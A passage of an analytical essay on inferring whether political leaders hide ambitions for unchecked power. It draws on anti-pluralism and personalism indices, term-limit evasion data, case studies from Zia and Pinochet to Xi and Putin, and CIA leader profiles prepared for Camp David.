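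- how clearly they were committed to free elections, free speech and a free press
- whether they demonised their opponents
- whether they discouraged violence against domestic opponents
- how often they thought the majority's will should override minority rights

Manifestos would have been a poor substitute for these ratings. In 2017, the manifesto of the far-right Alternative for Germany scored 4.08 on a standard measure of favourable mentions of democracy, while that of Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats scored 0.74.

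Medzihorsky and Lindberg combine the four ratings into an anti-pluralism index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = 1 − Φ[(2P + V + M + 0.5D) / 4.5]

P is the rating for commitment to the democratic process, V for violence, M for minority rights and D for treatment of opponents. On each, zero is roughly average and a higher number is more democratic. Φ converts the result into a share of the normal curve. A party with average ratings on everything scores 0.50. Lowering only its rating for the democratic process by one unit raises the score to 0.67, while lowering only its rating for treatment of opponents by one unit raises it to 0.54.

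Because of these weights, a party that demonises its opponents doesn't necessarily score high. Experts thought the British Conservatives in 2019 demonised their opponents about as much as the Republicans had in 2016. But the Conservatives scored 0.35 on the index and the Republicans 0.69, mainly because the experts had fewer doubts that the Conservatives rejected violence and supported the democratic process.

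Medzihorsky and Lindberg call a party anti-pluralist if it scores above 0.43. They looked at 771 elections in democracies and checked whether the country was in substantial democratic decline a year later, meaning its score on a widely used measure of electoral democracy had fallen by more than 10 percent.

| Party that won or kept power | Decline | No decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pluralist | 56 (29%) | 137 (71%) | 193 |
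| Pluralist | 36 (6%) | 542 (94%) | 578 |

Decline was nearly five times as common after an anti-pluralist party won. But 71 percent of these victories were not followed by a decline within the first year, and 36 of the 92 declines happened without such a victory beforehand.

The table also gives us a likelihood ratio based on real cases, which the earlier invented examples could not. The winner was anti-pluralist in 61 percent of the elections that decline followed and 20 percent of the others, so the ratio is about 3. That is enough to raise the chance of decline from 12 percent, the average for all 771 elections, to 29 percent. (It is a ratio for what happened to the country, and the ratio for a leader's motive could be higher or lower.)

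The index also predicted decline better than the alternatives. Given one election followed by decline and one that wasn't, a model using only the index gave the first the higher risk 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a model using only populism and 50 percent for guessing. Ratings of commitment to the democratic process and ratings of violence each did almost as well alone, at 77 percent.

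These figures probably make the test look more accurate than it is. V-Party dates from 2020, so the experts who rated Hugo Chávez's party as it was before the 1998 election, when it scored 0.95, already knew what he had gone on to do to Venezuela. Hindsight can't have determined every rating, since the same experts put the parties of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Viktor Orbán in Hungary in the pluralist range when they first appear in the data. Many of the 771 elections also returned a government to office, and its rating may reflect damage it had already begun to do. Medzihorsky and Lindberg reran their models for new governments only and report similar estimates.

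The false alarms are hard to interpret too. Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, scored 0.72 in 2001, and Italian democracy survived his years in government largely intact. Medzihorsky and Lindberg credit Italy's institutions with withstanding the pressure. If they are right, we can infer little about what Berlusconi wanted from the absence of decline. He may have meant much of what he said and failed to carry it out, or he may have been attacking judges and opponents to win votes.

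### Presidents who try to outstay their terms

A president's attempt to stay beyond his term is usually his own decision, whereas the index describes a whole party's leadership. It is also easy to tell when he has passed the limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final term was due to end between 2000 and 2018. It identifies 60 attempts to get around the limit, six of them for the benefit of a past or future president.

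| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright. Leaders who had first won power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. A third of the attempts failed, mostly because of public resistance. In Burkina Faso, for example, protesters burned down the parliament building. Courts stopped only one attempt, in Colombia, and helped in 30 percent of the successful ones.

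Versteeg and colleagues counted any formal step, such as introducing an amendment. They counted less formal proposals only if the president took concrete action that caused serious public conflict. They therefore counted Zambia's Frederick Chiluba, although he withdrew his bill the day before it was due in parliament.

A president's attempt to loosen term limits shows that he wants to keep his post, but not necessarily that he wants unchecked power. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe won an amendment that let him serve a second term, then tried for a third. When the Constitutional Court ruled against him in 2010, he obeyed the ruling and left office.

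Attempts to stay in office are also too common to be strong evidence of an unusual ambition. Versteeg and colleagues found that, outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay. Suppose that 10 percent of those presidents wanted unchecked control. Even if all of them tried to stay, they would make up only a fifth of those who tried. So either more than 10 percent of these presidents want unchecked control, or many try to stay for other reasons, such as fear of prosecution once they leave.

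### What the personalism index measures

A leader can also gain control while obeying every term limit, by filling the army and the ruling party with people who depend on him. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measured this with an index of personalism, meaning one person's dominance over the rest of a regime. The index is based on eight questions about a dictator, answered for each year.

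*Appointments*
- Does he personally control appointments to high office?

A head of state's handling of the security forces can show several warning signs. He may personally control the security services, create armed units loyal to himself, promote officers for their loyalty, or purge officers.

A head of state's control over the ruling party can be a warning sign. The relevant questions are whether he created the party, whether he chooses the members of its top committee, and whether that committee merely approves what he has decided.

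A statistical model combines the answers into one score, giving more weight to the questions that best separate personal dictators from the rest. Wright found in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* that personalism is largely separate from how undemocratic a country is. A repressive regime can score low if its leader really shares power with a committee.

The index measures the power a leader already has, so inferring his motive from it can go wrong in at least two ways. A leader who badly wants personal control but faces a united army will score low. Another may score high because fear drove him to take more control. After the Gulf War, with rebels fighting him and the United States calling for a coup, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay. This made his rule more personal, but almost any dictator in that position would have wanted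 loyal troops. A score that keeps rising when nobody threatens the leader is better evidence of what he wants.

In *Personalism in Democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021) adapted the index to elected leaders. Eight of its ten items describe the leader's past before taking office, and the two most informative are whether he created the party that backed him and how long he had belonged to it. The researchers chose such items so that the score would not depend on what a leader later did to courts or the press. They found that higher scores went with a higher chance of democratic erosion, and they recommend treating the election of a leader who founded his own party as a red flag. This is sensible as a statistical warning, but an outsider may found a party because the existing ones would never nominate him, as Emmanuel Macron did in France in 2016.

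### Xi's removal of the presidential limit

In February 2018 the Chinese Communist Party published a package of constitutional amendments. One of them, buried in the middle, removed the president's limit of two five-year terms. China's legislature approved the package in March with 99.8 percent of nearly 3,000 votes. Under the old limit, Xi Jinping would have had to give up the presidency in 2023, but he began a third term that year.

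The amendment gave Xi less power than it appears to. He rules mainly as head of the party and of the Central Military Commission, and neither post had a constitutional term limit. Officials said the change brought the presidency into line with the other two posts. That reason is not very convincing, because the party could also have aligned the three by limiting the other two. That April, the Financial Times reported that Xi had told foreign visitors he personally opposed lifelong rule.

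The amendment is strong evidence that Xi wanted to be able to stay president after 2023. As Versteeg and colleagues point out, China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it. But it evidently thought the term limit was too plain to ignore. The lopsided vote shows how little resistance Xi faced, so it is evidence of his power rather than his ambition. We can't tell from either the amendment or the vote whether he wanted control for its own sake or thought the country would be unstable under anyone else.

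Frantz and colleagues name China under Xi as a regime that has become less collegial and more personalist. The answers to some of the eight questions fit this. His allies filled the party's top committee in 2022, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The party accused them of corruption, which may well be true, but a leader removing rivals would probably make the same accusation. However, Xi did not create the party he depends on, which is much older than his rule.

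### Putin's 2020 reset

Vladimir Putin left Russia's presidency on time in 2008. The constitution then barred only a third consecutive term, so he became prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev and returned as president in 2012. Versteeg and colleagues treat this as the best-known case of a leader successfully keeping power through a successor he could control. It also fits the argument in *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) that would-be authoritarians are more willing to obey a term limit if they can come back later. It would have been a serious mistake to read Putin's departure in 2008 as proof of restraint.

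In January 2020 Putin said it would be worrying to return to the late Soviet practice of leaders staying in office until they died. In March, Valentina Tereshkova, a member of parliament, proposed not counting Putin's earlier terms towards the presidential term limit. Putin came to parliament the same day and agreed, provided that the Constitutional Court did too. The court approved within a week, and the official result of that summer's national vote was 78 percent in favour. Putin can now stay in office until 2036. He told state television that without this option, officials would spend their time looking for a successor instead of working.

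Putin's explanation is partly plausible, since a president whose departure date is known does lose influence. But it doesn't explain why he ran again in 2024, since he could have kept the option without using it. The same amendments set a limit of two terms in total, which made the rules stricter for everyone except Putin and Medvedev. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that term limits are bad for Russia.

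Fear of what would happen to him out of office could also explain Putin's conduct. In December 2020 he signed a law that gives former presidents lifelong immunity from prosecution. If he mainly feared prosecution, the law should have made leaving easier, though he may not have trusted a successor to keep it.

Answering the personalism questions for Putin would support the same conclusion. In 2016 he created a National Guard that reports directly to him and put his former bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov, in charge. The Kremlin said the force would fight terrorism and organised crime. Together, the placeholder president, the term-limit reset and the new force are much better evidence of a lasting wish to stay in power and be secure than any one of them alone. They don't show whether he had that wish when he first took office or developed it later.

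### Trump's statements about a third term

The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president of the United States more than twice. In 2018 Trump told donors that Xi was now "president for life" and added, "Maybe we'll have to give that a shot someday." Versteeg and colleagues took the remark as a joke and did not count it.

After his second election, Trump sounded more serious about a third term. Hacking, but Legal's *'Not Joking'* quotes him saying in 2025 that he was "not joking" about one and that "there are methods". *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) notes that his family company, the Trump Organization, sold "Trump 2028" merchandise. But in May 2025 he told NBC that he was not looking to serve a third term. In October he said it was "pretty clear" that he wasn't allowed to run, and he called returning through the vice presidency "too cute".

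Lawyers disagree about whether Trump could return to power through the vice presidency. An article in The Bulwark argued that he could run for vice president under JD Vance and remain in charge, as Putin did under Medvedev. The Twenty-second Amendment forbids electing someone president a third time, but a vice president can take over without being elected president. The UnPopulist's *Nice Try, President Trump, But There Is No Third-Term Presidential Loophole* replied that the best reading of the whole Constitution rules this out.

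By late 2026 the amendment was unchanged and Trump's term still had more than two years left. His remarks and the merchandise would not by themselves count as an attempt under Versteeg and colleagues' rules. Versteeg and colleagues also exclude any president whose term has not expired, because it is too hard to tell in advance who will leave office.

The remarks are weak evidence of motive, partly because he has contradicted them and partly because almost any second-term president would gain from making them. Politicians have more reason to obey a president they think might stay in office. He may also make them because he enjoys provoking his opponents. His conduct after the 2020 election is better evidence of how he treats limits he dislikes, although he denies doing anything wrong. Asking Congress for an amendment, going to court over his eligibility or joining a ticket in 2028 would be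 much stronger evidence than anything he has said about a third term.

His past gives a mixed result on the personalism index for democracies. He had never held office for the Republican Party before he became president, which raises the score, but he did not create the party.

### Jerry Rawlings and leaving on time

Jerry Rawlings of Ghana respected his term limit, although his early conduct would have made him an obvious danger on Levitsky and Ziblatt's first criterion. He took power in a coup in 1979, handed it to an elected government within months, and overthrew that government in 1981. He then won elections in 1992 and 1996 under a new constitution that allowed two terms. He left office when his second term ended in January 2001, and the opposition took over peacefully.

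When Rawlings left office, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that he had changed, or that the coups had been a poor guide to what he wanted. Much later, he admitted that he had wanted to stay. According to Versteeg and colleagues, he said he never tried because he knew he would fail. His departure was therefore much better evidence of the limits on a Ghanaian president than of his own wishes.

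A departure is more reassuring when the leader had a real chance of staying. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania had led a coup in 2008, and members of his party petitioned to abolish the term limit for him. He stepped down in 2019 anyway. However, his successor was a fellow general and longtime ally, so outsiders could not tell at the time whether Abdel Aziz was giving up power or expected to keep it through a friend.

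## Leaders who hid their ambition before taking power

Rawlings wanted to stay in office, hid it and left on time. Other leaders took control weeks or months after someone promoted them because they seemed safe. Writers looking back often conclude that such a man had been hiding his ambition all along, but there are three possible explanations:

- He wanted control from the start and hid it. We would expect preparations, or remarks to people he trusted, from before he had any real chance.
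- He began to want control once he could get it. We would expect few early preparations, and demands that grew with each success.
- He feared losing his post or his life. We would expect him to act when threatened, and perhaps to accept a safe way out.

Knowing that a leader later seized power makes it hard to tell whether he had been hiding his ambition. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Even when he asked them to ignore the ending, they rated it as more likely than did people who hadn't been told. Similarly, a biographer who knows that a general staged a coup can easily see his earlier humility as pretense.

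| Leader | Promotion | What he did next | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zia ul-Haq | Army chief of Pakistan, March 1976 | Coup, July 1977 | 16 months |
| Augusto Pinochet | Army chief of Chile, August 1973 | Coup, September 1973 | Under 3 weeks |
| Abdel Fattah el-Sisi | Defence minister of Egypt, August 2012 | Removed the president, July 2013 | Under 11 months |
| Xi Jinping | Head of the Chinese Communist Party, November 2012 | End of the presidential term limit, March 2018 | Over 5 years |

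### Zia ul-Haq under Bhutto

Generals had ruled Pakistan from 1958 to 1971, so Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had good reason to choose his army chief carefully. The retiring chief, Tikka Khan, recommended another officer in writing, but Bhutto chose Zia, the most junior of the eight lieutenant generals available. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, his reasons for passing over the other seven are still not completely clear.

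The Los Angeles Times' *Career Soldier Zia Became One of Asia's Canniest Political Leaders* gives the usual explanation for why Bhutto chose Zia as army chief, which is that he liked Zia's seeming lack of political ambition. A blog post, *Why did Bhutto Select Zia as Chief*, attributes the choice to Zia's obsequious manner and adds that Bhutto distrusted a more senior general who had been close to an earlier military ruler.

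Zia seemed modest. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Profile; Pakistan's General Zia*, he arrived at a formal wedding in 1969 on a crowded local bus, while far more junior officers came in official cars. He was also very attentive to Bhutto. Fellow officers and biographers say he had his own tailor make Bhutto a uniform, swore loyalty to him on a Quran, and called on him late in the day just to say that he had checked the security of Bhutto's lodgings.

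Bhutto also seems to have thought that Zia couldn't take power even if he wanted to. Zia's family were refugees from the Indian side of Punjab, and he belonged to a community with few officers, so he had no obvious following in the army. This was a serious mistake, because Pakistani soldiers obeyed their chief whatever his background. When Bhutto's aide Rafi Raza urged caution, Bhutto compared himself to Hitler, replying that if a Bavarian could master the Prussian army, he could master the Punjabi one.

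There was some evidence against Zia at the time. In 1970, as acting head of a Pakistani training mission in Jordan, he exceeded his orders by helping to direct the king's forces in a civil war. His commanding officer recommended a court martial, but a friendly general talked the president out of it. Later, while presiding over the trial of officers who had plotted against Bhutto, Zia often bypassed the army chief to brief Bhutto directly. Another superior gave him a bad report for going over his head. Bhutto apparently saw Zia's conduct in Jordan as proof of loyalty to a ruler, but it also showed that Zia would exceed his authority when this pleased someone powerful.

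We should be careful with these stories, since many come from memoirs that officers wrote after the coup. The stories show that Zia badly wanted promotion, which is much more common than wanting to rule a country.

In March 1977 the opposition accused Bhutto of rigging an election, and months of violent protests followed. Zia deposed him on 5 July and promised elections in October. At the end of July he released Bhutto, who drew large crowds. Zia had him rearrested in September and then cancelled the elections. *Sins of the Father* (ADST, 2013) describes Bhutto's trial for authorising the murder of a political opponent. The trial ended with Bhutto's execution in April 1979. Zia ruled until he died in a plane crash in 1988.

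No document from before 1977 shows Zia planning to rule, so the evidence favours ambition that grew with opportunity. Fear probably explains much of what he did after the coup. Pakistan's 1973 constitution treated overthrowing it as high treason, which carried the death penalty, and Bhutto might well have won a free election. But fear of Bhutto can't explain why Zia stayed in power for another nine years after executing him.

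### Pinochet under Allende

Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president, appointed Augusto Pinochet on the advice of the outgoing army chief, Carlos Prats. Allende's daughter Isabel said Prats's advice was why her father believed in Pinochet until the end, according to the Inquirer's *Pinochet and Allende*. When the coup began, Allende was still telling people to call Pinochet because "he's one of us".

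Prats had reasons for his advice. Pinochet had helped him put down the revolt when a tank unit attacked the presidential palace on 29 June 1973. The plotters didn't count on Pinochet either. According to a CIA report from that summer, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023), they did not consider him a "suitable replacement for Prats". If officers looking for allies thought this, Allende's mistake was understandable.

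Most historians have written that Pinochet joined the plot on 9 September, two days before the coup. Téllez Lúgaro (2021), in *Ni tan pronto ni tan tarde*, argues from American documents and Chilean memoirs that he joined earlier. The main evidence is:

- *February 1973.* An American colonel asked Pinochet when he planned to act. He answered that the forces would wait until people went into the streets to demand it, because acting too soon would unite everyone against them.
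- *20 August.* An admiral in the plot sent a colleague a coded note that Pinochet was completely decided.
- *24 August.* On the day he formally became army chief, Pinochet told a private meeting that the army planned to wipe out a far-left group. A CIA informant was in the room.
- *1 and 2 September.* The plotters presented their plan to the heads of the army, navy and air force, who approved it.
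- *7 September.* The American embassy reported that Pinochet and two other commanders had agreed to act at 8 a.m. on Monday 10 September.

The embassy's message is much stronger evidence than the later accounts because it was sent before the coup and gave a date and time. However, according to a CIA report the next day, Pinochet had promised only that the army would not oppose the navy. The coded note comes from a plotter's memoir published in 1988. The CIA's account of the early September meetings dates from after the coup, when officers had a strong incentive to claim they had been involved from the start. Pinochet later claimed, in his book *El día decisivo*, that he had been preparing since 1972.

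Pinochet had probably joined the coup plot by 7 September, but it is less certain that he was committed to it in August. The CIA (2000), in a report to Congress, described Pinochet, who had replaced Prats, as "not a coup plotter, but apparently willing to concede to a coup". His involvement in military planning that July doesn't settle the question either. The Academia de Historia Militar's *El agitado mes de agosto de 1973* (2023) points out that the order for one of the plans was official, and that an army may legitimately plan for an uprising. Téllez Lúgaro replies that another plan concealed preparations for a coup beneath official security measures.

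Pinochet may also have been afraid. In late August he told a visitor that he was resigned to a coup if every other solution failed, and the visitor thought the prospect of a massacre terrified him. Téllez Lúgaro considers this an act. But Pinochet had given the American colonel the same condition six months earlier, that the public must demand a coup first, so he may simply have been afraid of joining one that failed. Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, said in 1998 that Pinochet hadn't wanted to act and feared for his life. (Leigh had a grudge, since Pinochet had thrown him out of the junta in 1978.)

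Pinochet's ambitions clearly grew after the coup. According to the CIA, the four members of the junta agreed verbally to take turns as president. Pinochet filled an advisory committee with loyal army officers, and the committee soon recommended dropping the rotation. He became Supreme Leader in December 1974. He deceived Allende for days, possibly weeks, but the evidence that he had long hidden a plan to rule Chile is weak. The evidence fits a cautious man who joined the coup late and then took as much power as he could.

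### Sisi under Morsi

Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood became president of Egypt in June 2012. In August he retired the country's two most senior officers and made Sisi, the head of military intelligence, defence minister and commander of the armed forces. Sisi was younger than the men he replaced, had dealt with the Brotherhood on the army's behalf, and was openly devout. Some Egyptian commentators accused him of being loyal to the Brotherhood.

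Morsi could infer very little from Sisi's piety about whether Sisi would obey an elected president. There was better evidence of Sisi's loyalty to the army. In 2011 he had defended forced "virginity tests" on detained women, telling Amnesty International that they protected soldiers from accusations of rape. This suggested that he would put the army's interests first, but not that he wanted to govern.

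Sisi's independence showed gradually. In December 2012 he invited Morsi and the opposition to talks, but called them off. In January he warned that the political conflict could lead to the state's collapse. After enormous protests on 30 June 2013, he gave the politicians 48 hours to reach an agreement, and removed Morsi when they didn't. Sisi says he acted on the people's demands and prevented a civil war. When *The Washington Post* asked him that August whether he would run for president, he said that some people "don't aspire for authority" and that he was one of them. He won the presidency the following May with an official 97 percent of the vote. Constitutional changes in 2019 allow him to stay in office until 2030.

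The best evidence that Sisi had long been ambitious is a recording leaked in December 2013, in which he described a dream where he told the late president Anwar Sadat that he knew he would become president himself. But he was speaking after he had removed Morsi, and people often remember omens once they have come true. Fear is also a plausible motive, because Morsi had already shown that he could dismiss the head of the army. The gradual warnings best fit the explanation that Sisi was responding to a growing opportunity, although we can't rule out an earlier plan. An outsider who knew only Sisi's conduct before August 2012 would have had little reason to predict his presidency.

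### Xi before 2012

Xi owed his rise to several groups in the Communist Party rather than to one patron. *China's Crown Princeling* (2007), a China Business Intelligence column, named Vice President Zeng Qinghong and the network of former president Jiang Zemin as his backers. It predicted, five years before Xi took over, that he would be far more powerful than Hu Jintao, the president at the time.

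Many journalists expected Xi Jinping to be a reformer. In November 2012 a *Christian Science Monitor* report described him as "considered a cautious reformer" and noted that his father had been a reformist. In January 2013 Nicholas Kristof predicted in *The New York Times* that Xi would revive economic reform and probably allow some political easing. His father's politics were weak evidence of Xi's own, because sons often disagree with their fathers and Xi had made his career by fitting in with the party.

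A better source was already public by December 2010, when Rediff (2010) and other outlets reported on a confidential cable that WikiLeaks had obtained. The US Embassy in Beijing had sent the cable, *Portrait of Vice President Xi Jinping* (2009), to Washington in November 2009. It was based on interviews with a professor who had once been Xi's close friend. The two had lived across the hall from each other and talked almost daily from 1977 to 1982.

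The professor called Xi "exceptionally ambitious". He said that Xi had joined the party in 1974, while his father was still in prison, and had chosen to survive "by becoming redder than the red". In 1982 Xi left a good job in Beijing for a post in a rural county, telling the professor that this was his "only path to central power". The professor also thought Xi believed that the children of China's revolutionaries deserved to rule the country. He described Xi as uninterested in money but thought he might be "corrupted by power".

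The professor's account in the cable was much better evidence about Xi than his father's reformism. The professor correctly guessed that Xi would attack corruption aggressively if he became party leader. He also said that Xi believed in rule by a committed party elite, which was a good reason not to expect him to loosen the party's hold. In February 2012 a Wall Street Journal column, *Who Will Tell the Truth About China?*, used the cable to mock "credulous Western reporting" on Xi's image as a man who knew poverty.

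But the professor's account may also be unreliable. He hadn't met Xi in person since 1987, and he gave his interviews between 2007 and 2009, when Xi was already rising to the top. Hindsight may have influenced his memory of a young man with his "eye on the prize." He had also felt betrayed when Xi joined the party. He said that Xi had no ambition to confront the United States, which looks less accurate now. In a speech in Mexico in early 2009, Xi had already complained about foreigners "with full bellies" who pointed fingers at China. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Chinese television stations were not allowed to show the footage.

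As US vice president, Joe Biden spent time with Xi before Xi took power. The Lowy Institute's *Party Man* reports that Biden and his advisers expected Xi to be tougher and more ambitious for his country than Hu, but probably still underestimated him.

The cable is good evidence that Xi wanted to reach the top, but nearly everyone who gets that far in the Chinese Communist Party must want it. It did not show that he would remove limits on his own power once he got there. According to the professor, Xi did not hide his ambition from a close friend but "never showed his hand" more widely. The idea that Xi hid his ambition therefore fits his pursuit of high office fairly well, but there is no comparable evidence from before 2012 that he wanted to stay in power indefinitely.

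The later steps could reflect opportunity, since his anti-corruption campaign removed powerful rivals. They could also reflect fear, because a leader who has jailed such people may not feel safe in retirement. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right.

### Leaders who announced their aims

Some leaders hid little of their ambition before taking power. Adolf Hitler tried to seize power by force in Munich in 1923, and set out his contempt for parliamentary democracy in *Mein Kampf*. In September 1930 he told a court in Leipzig that he would take power legally, then reshape the state, and that heads would roll. Conservative politicians still persuaded President Hindenburg to make him chancellor in January 1933. They gave the Nazis only three cabinet posts, including Hitler's, and Franz von Papen, the vice-chancellor, boasted that within two months they would have pushed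 Hitler into a corner. In March, parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without its consent.

Others had discounted Hitler's words much earlier. In November 1922 *The New York Times* reported that well-informed sources thought his antisemitism was less genuine than it sounded, and was mainly a way to attract followers. Discounting extreme speeches is often sensible, because politicians do exaggerate to win support. But by the time Papen dismissed the danger, Hitler had already led an armed revolt, which was very risky and so harder to dismiss as exaggeration.

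Hugo Chávez is a more mixed case. As a lieutenant colonel, he led a failed coup against Venezuela's elected government in February 1992. On television he told his men to surrender because they had not achieved their objectives "for now". President Rafael Caldera freed him in 1994 and, according to Levitsky and Ziblatt, considered him a passing fad. During the 1998 campaign Chávez promised to leave office after five years. He won, replaced the constitution, and in 2009 won a referendum to abolish term limits. He was still president when he died in 2013. Not all of his voters misjudged him, since many knew about the coup and supported him anyway because they were angry at the established parties.

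Papen wrongly thought he could control Hitler, who was loud, when he promoted him. Bhutto made a similar mistake when he promoted Zia, who was humble. Better evidence about Hitler's motives would not have helped Papen much, since he already knew roughly what Hitler wanted.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Zia, Pinochet, Sisi and Xi all seemed safe to the people who promoted them, but these cases don't tell us how often people who seem safe turn out to be dangerous. The four are famous because they took control, and historians rarely write about generals who flattered a prime minister, commanded the army and then retired.

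Suppose that 300 army chiefs owe their jobs to nervous politicians. (These numbers are invented.)

| How he seemed before promotion | Later seized power | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 12 | 228 | 240 |
| Ambitious | 6 | 54 | 60 |

A general's apparent modesty is slightly reassuring, since 5 percent of the generals who seemed modest seized power, compared with 10 percent of those who seemed ambitious. The likelihood ratio for seeming modest is about 0.8. Someone who read only about the coups might wrongly conclude that modesty is a warning sign, because 12 of the 18 generals who seized power had seemed modest.

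To calculate this for real officers, researchers would need to list everyone promoted to such posts, including those who served quietly, and record who had a realistic chance to take power. They would also need people who did not know what each man did later to rate how he seemed, using only documents from before his promotion. No published study appears to have done this. Versteeg and colleagues come closest, because they include presidents who left on time, but they did not rate how any of them seemed beforehand.

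Even that study would miss the officers nobody promoted. If a prime minister passes over every general who seems ambitious, we never learn how many would have staged a coup as army chief. A bank has the same problem judging its lending rules, because it can't see whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

Ten men served as Pakistan's army chief between 1972 and 2022, and two of them, Zia and Pervez Musharraf, took over the government. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had also promoted Musharraf over more senior officers, partly because he seemed to lack a following. Musharraf's generals seized power in October 1999, within hours of Sharif dismissing him, so fear of losing his post explains his coup better than it explains Zia's. Tikka Khan was as compliant as Bhutto had hoped and retired on time. Two out of ten is a high rate, but it is only a rough guide because it covers one post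 in one country, and several of the other eight had a great deal of political influence without taking office.

Hu Jintao rose through the Chinese Communist Party, as Xi did, and seemed just as careful and colourless. He gave up all three of his top posts on schedule between November 2012 and March 2013. An outsider who went by their cautious manner would have judged both men the same way.

### Selection by a suspicious superior

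A ruler who fears betrayal will avoid anyone who looks ambitious. Suppose he has 100 candidates, of whom 30 want his job. Twenty of the 30 let it show, and he rejects them. He also rejects 10 of the 70 harmless candidates because they argue with him. He is left with 70 candidates, of whom 10 want his job. He has lowered the risk from 30 percent to about 14 percent, but those 10 are good at hiding their ambition, and he can't tell them from the other 60 because all 70 seem harmless.

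He may then choose the candidate who seems most devoted to him. This could easily make things worse, because people who want a post work harder to please whoever can give it to them. If 6 of the 10 hidden rivals flatter him lavishly, and 12 of the other 60 do, then a third of the flatterers want his job, a slightly higher share than among the original 100. Bhutto may have made this mistake when he took Zia's attentiveness as a sign that Zia had no ambitions.

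A suspicious ruler can also lose the people who would have protected him. An officer who annoys the president by calling an order illegal may be equally willing to tell his fellow officers that a coup is illegal. Prats blocked the plotters in Chile until he resigned in August 1973, after his fellow generals turned against him.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) studied a related problem in a mathematical model of dictators and their ministers. A competent minister is more dangerous to a dictator because he can better judge whether a plot will succeed, so the dictator may prefer a mediocre one. Bhutto likewise chose Zia, whom few people considered brilliant. The model assumes that the dictator can see how competent his ministers are, but Zia turned out to be a much shrewder politician than he had seemed.

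## How well intelligence agencies have read rulers' intentions

Bhutto judged Zia mostly by how Zia behaved towards him. An intelligence agency has better material, because it can draw on secret reports and question people who have negotiated with a ruler. The CIA has profiled foreign leaders since the 1950s, and enough of this work is now public to compare some of its analysts' judgements with what the leaders later did.

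### How the CIA built a profile

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, founded the CIA's Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. His *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979), a secret article for the agency's journal, explained how the center worked.

His staff began by asking officials at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council which leaders they most needed to understand. In the summer of 1976, for the first time, all of them gave top priority to the same leader, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt. The staff then read classified reports, biographies, and press and television profiles, and asked American officers abroad to look for whatever was missing.

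Post found it especially useful to interview people who had dealt with a leader. Diplomats' written reports focused on current political issues and left out much of what the diplomats had noticed about the leader's attitudes and negotiating style. Americans who had worked on Henry Kissinger's Middle East negotiations repeatedly told Post's staff that Sadat hated details and cared a great deal about his place in history.

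A leader's own account of his life helped when few Americans had met him. Menachem Begin, who became Israel's prime minister in June 1977, had spent 29 years in opposition and had little contact with American officials, but he had written two memoirs. He described arguing with his Soviet jailers about the details of Soviet law, and Post's staff took this as an example of his preoccupation with legal precision.

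CIA psychiatrists also studied how leaders reacted to stress, according to *In Memoriam* (Tsao, 2021), a tribute to Post and his colleague Laurence Cove. For example, analysts who profiled the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 thought it was hard to tell whether his anger was real, but they believed he hid his temper less well when tired (Mother Jones quotes this and several other profiles).

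Post wanted readers to be able to act on his profiles, so his staff tried to predict how a leader would respond to different approaches. They wrote that Sadat would make tactical concessions if someone persuaded him that he would still achieve his overall goals. Kissinger had already broken several deadlocks over technical details by appealing to those goals, so the prediction came from Sadat's past behaviour and needed little psychological theory.

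### The Camp David profiles

In August 1978 President Jimmy Carter was preparing to negotiate with Sadat and Begin at Camp David. He told CIA analysts that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". Post's centre gave him three papers:

- The paper on Sadat, titled "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex", described his growing preoccupation with his role in history and how a negotiator could use it.
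- The paper on Begin described him as increasingly rigid and inclined to oppose whatever others proposed.
- The third paper covered the problems of negotiating with both men at once, when one hated detail and the other insisted on it. It included recommendations, which Post's article does not list.

(The centre also made a short film about Begin. Brookings' *Jerrold Post*, written by a former colleague, recalls that it opened with photographs of concentration camps while Begin repeated the words "never again".)

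Some of the evidence was weaker than Post thought. His staff noticed that Sadat said "I" far more often after visiting Jerusalem in November 1977, and took this as a sign of growing self-regard. Carey and colleagues later found almost no relationship between narcissism and saying "I". Sadat was also giving many interviews about a decision he had made himself, which may explain the increase. The analysts had better evidence from accounts that he rejected bad news and increasingly listened only to advisers who shared his optimism.

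At a dinner that spring, a senior official suggested never putting Sadat and Begin in the same room. Carter did so in September, but after a few tense meetings he mostly negotiated with each man separately. They reached an agreement in 13 days and signed a peace treaty the following March.

Carter said afterwards that he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. He later wrote in Post's copy of his autobiography that Camp David would have been impossible without Post.

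Carter's praise is good evidence that he found the profiles useful, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate. He read them before the summit, so he was probably more likely to notice behaviour that fitted them. The talks also succeeded, which would have made him more generous towards everyone who had helped. And people are easily impressed by general descriptions of personality. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students identical personality sketches, which he presented as individual, and they rated them 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average.

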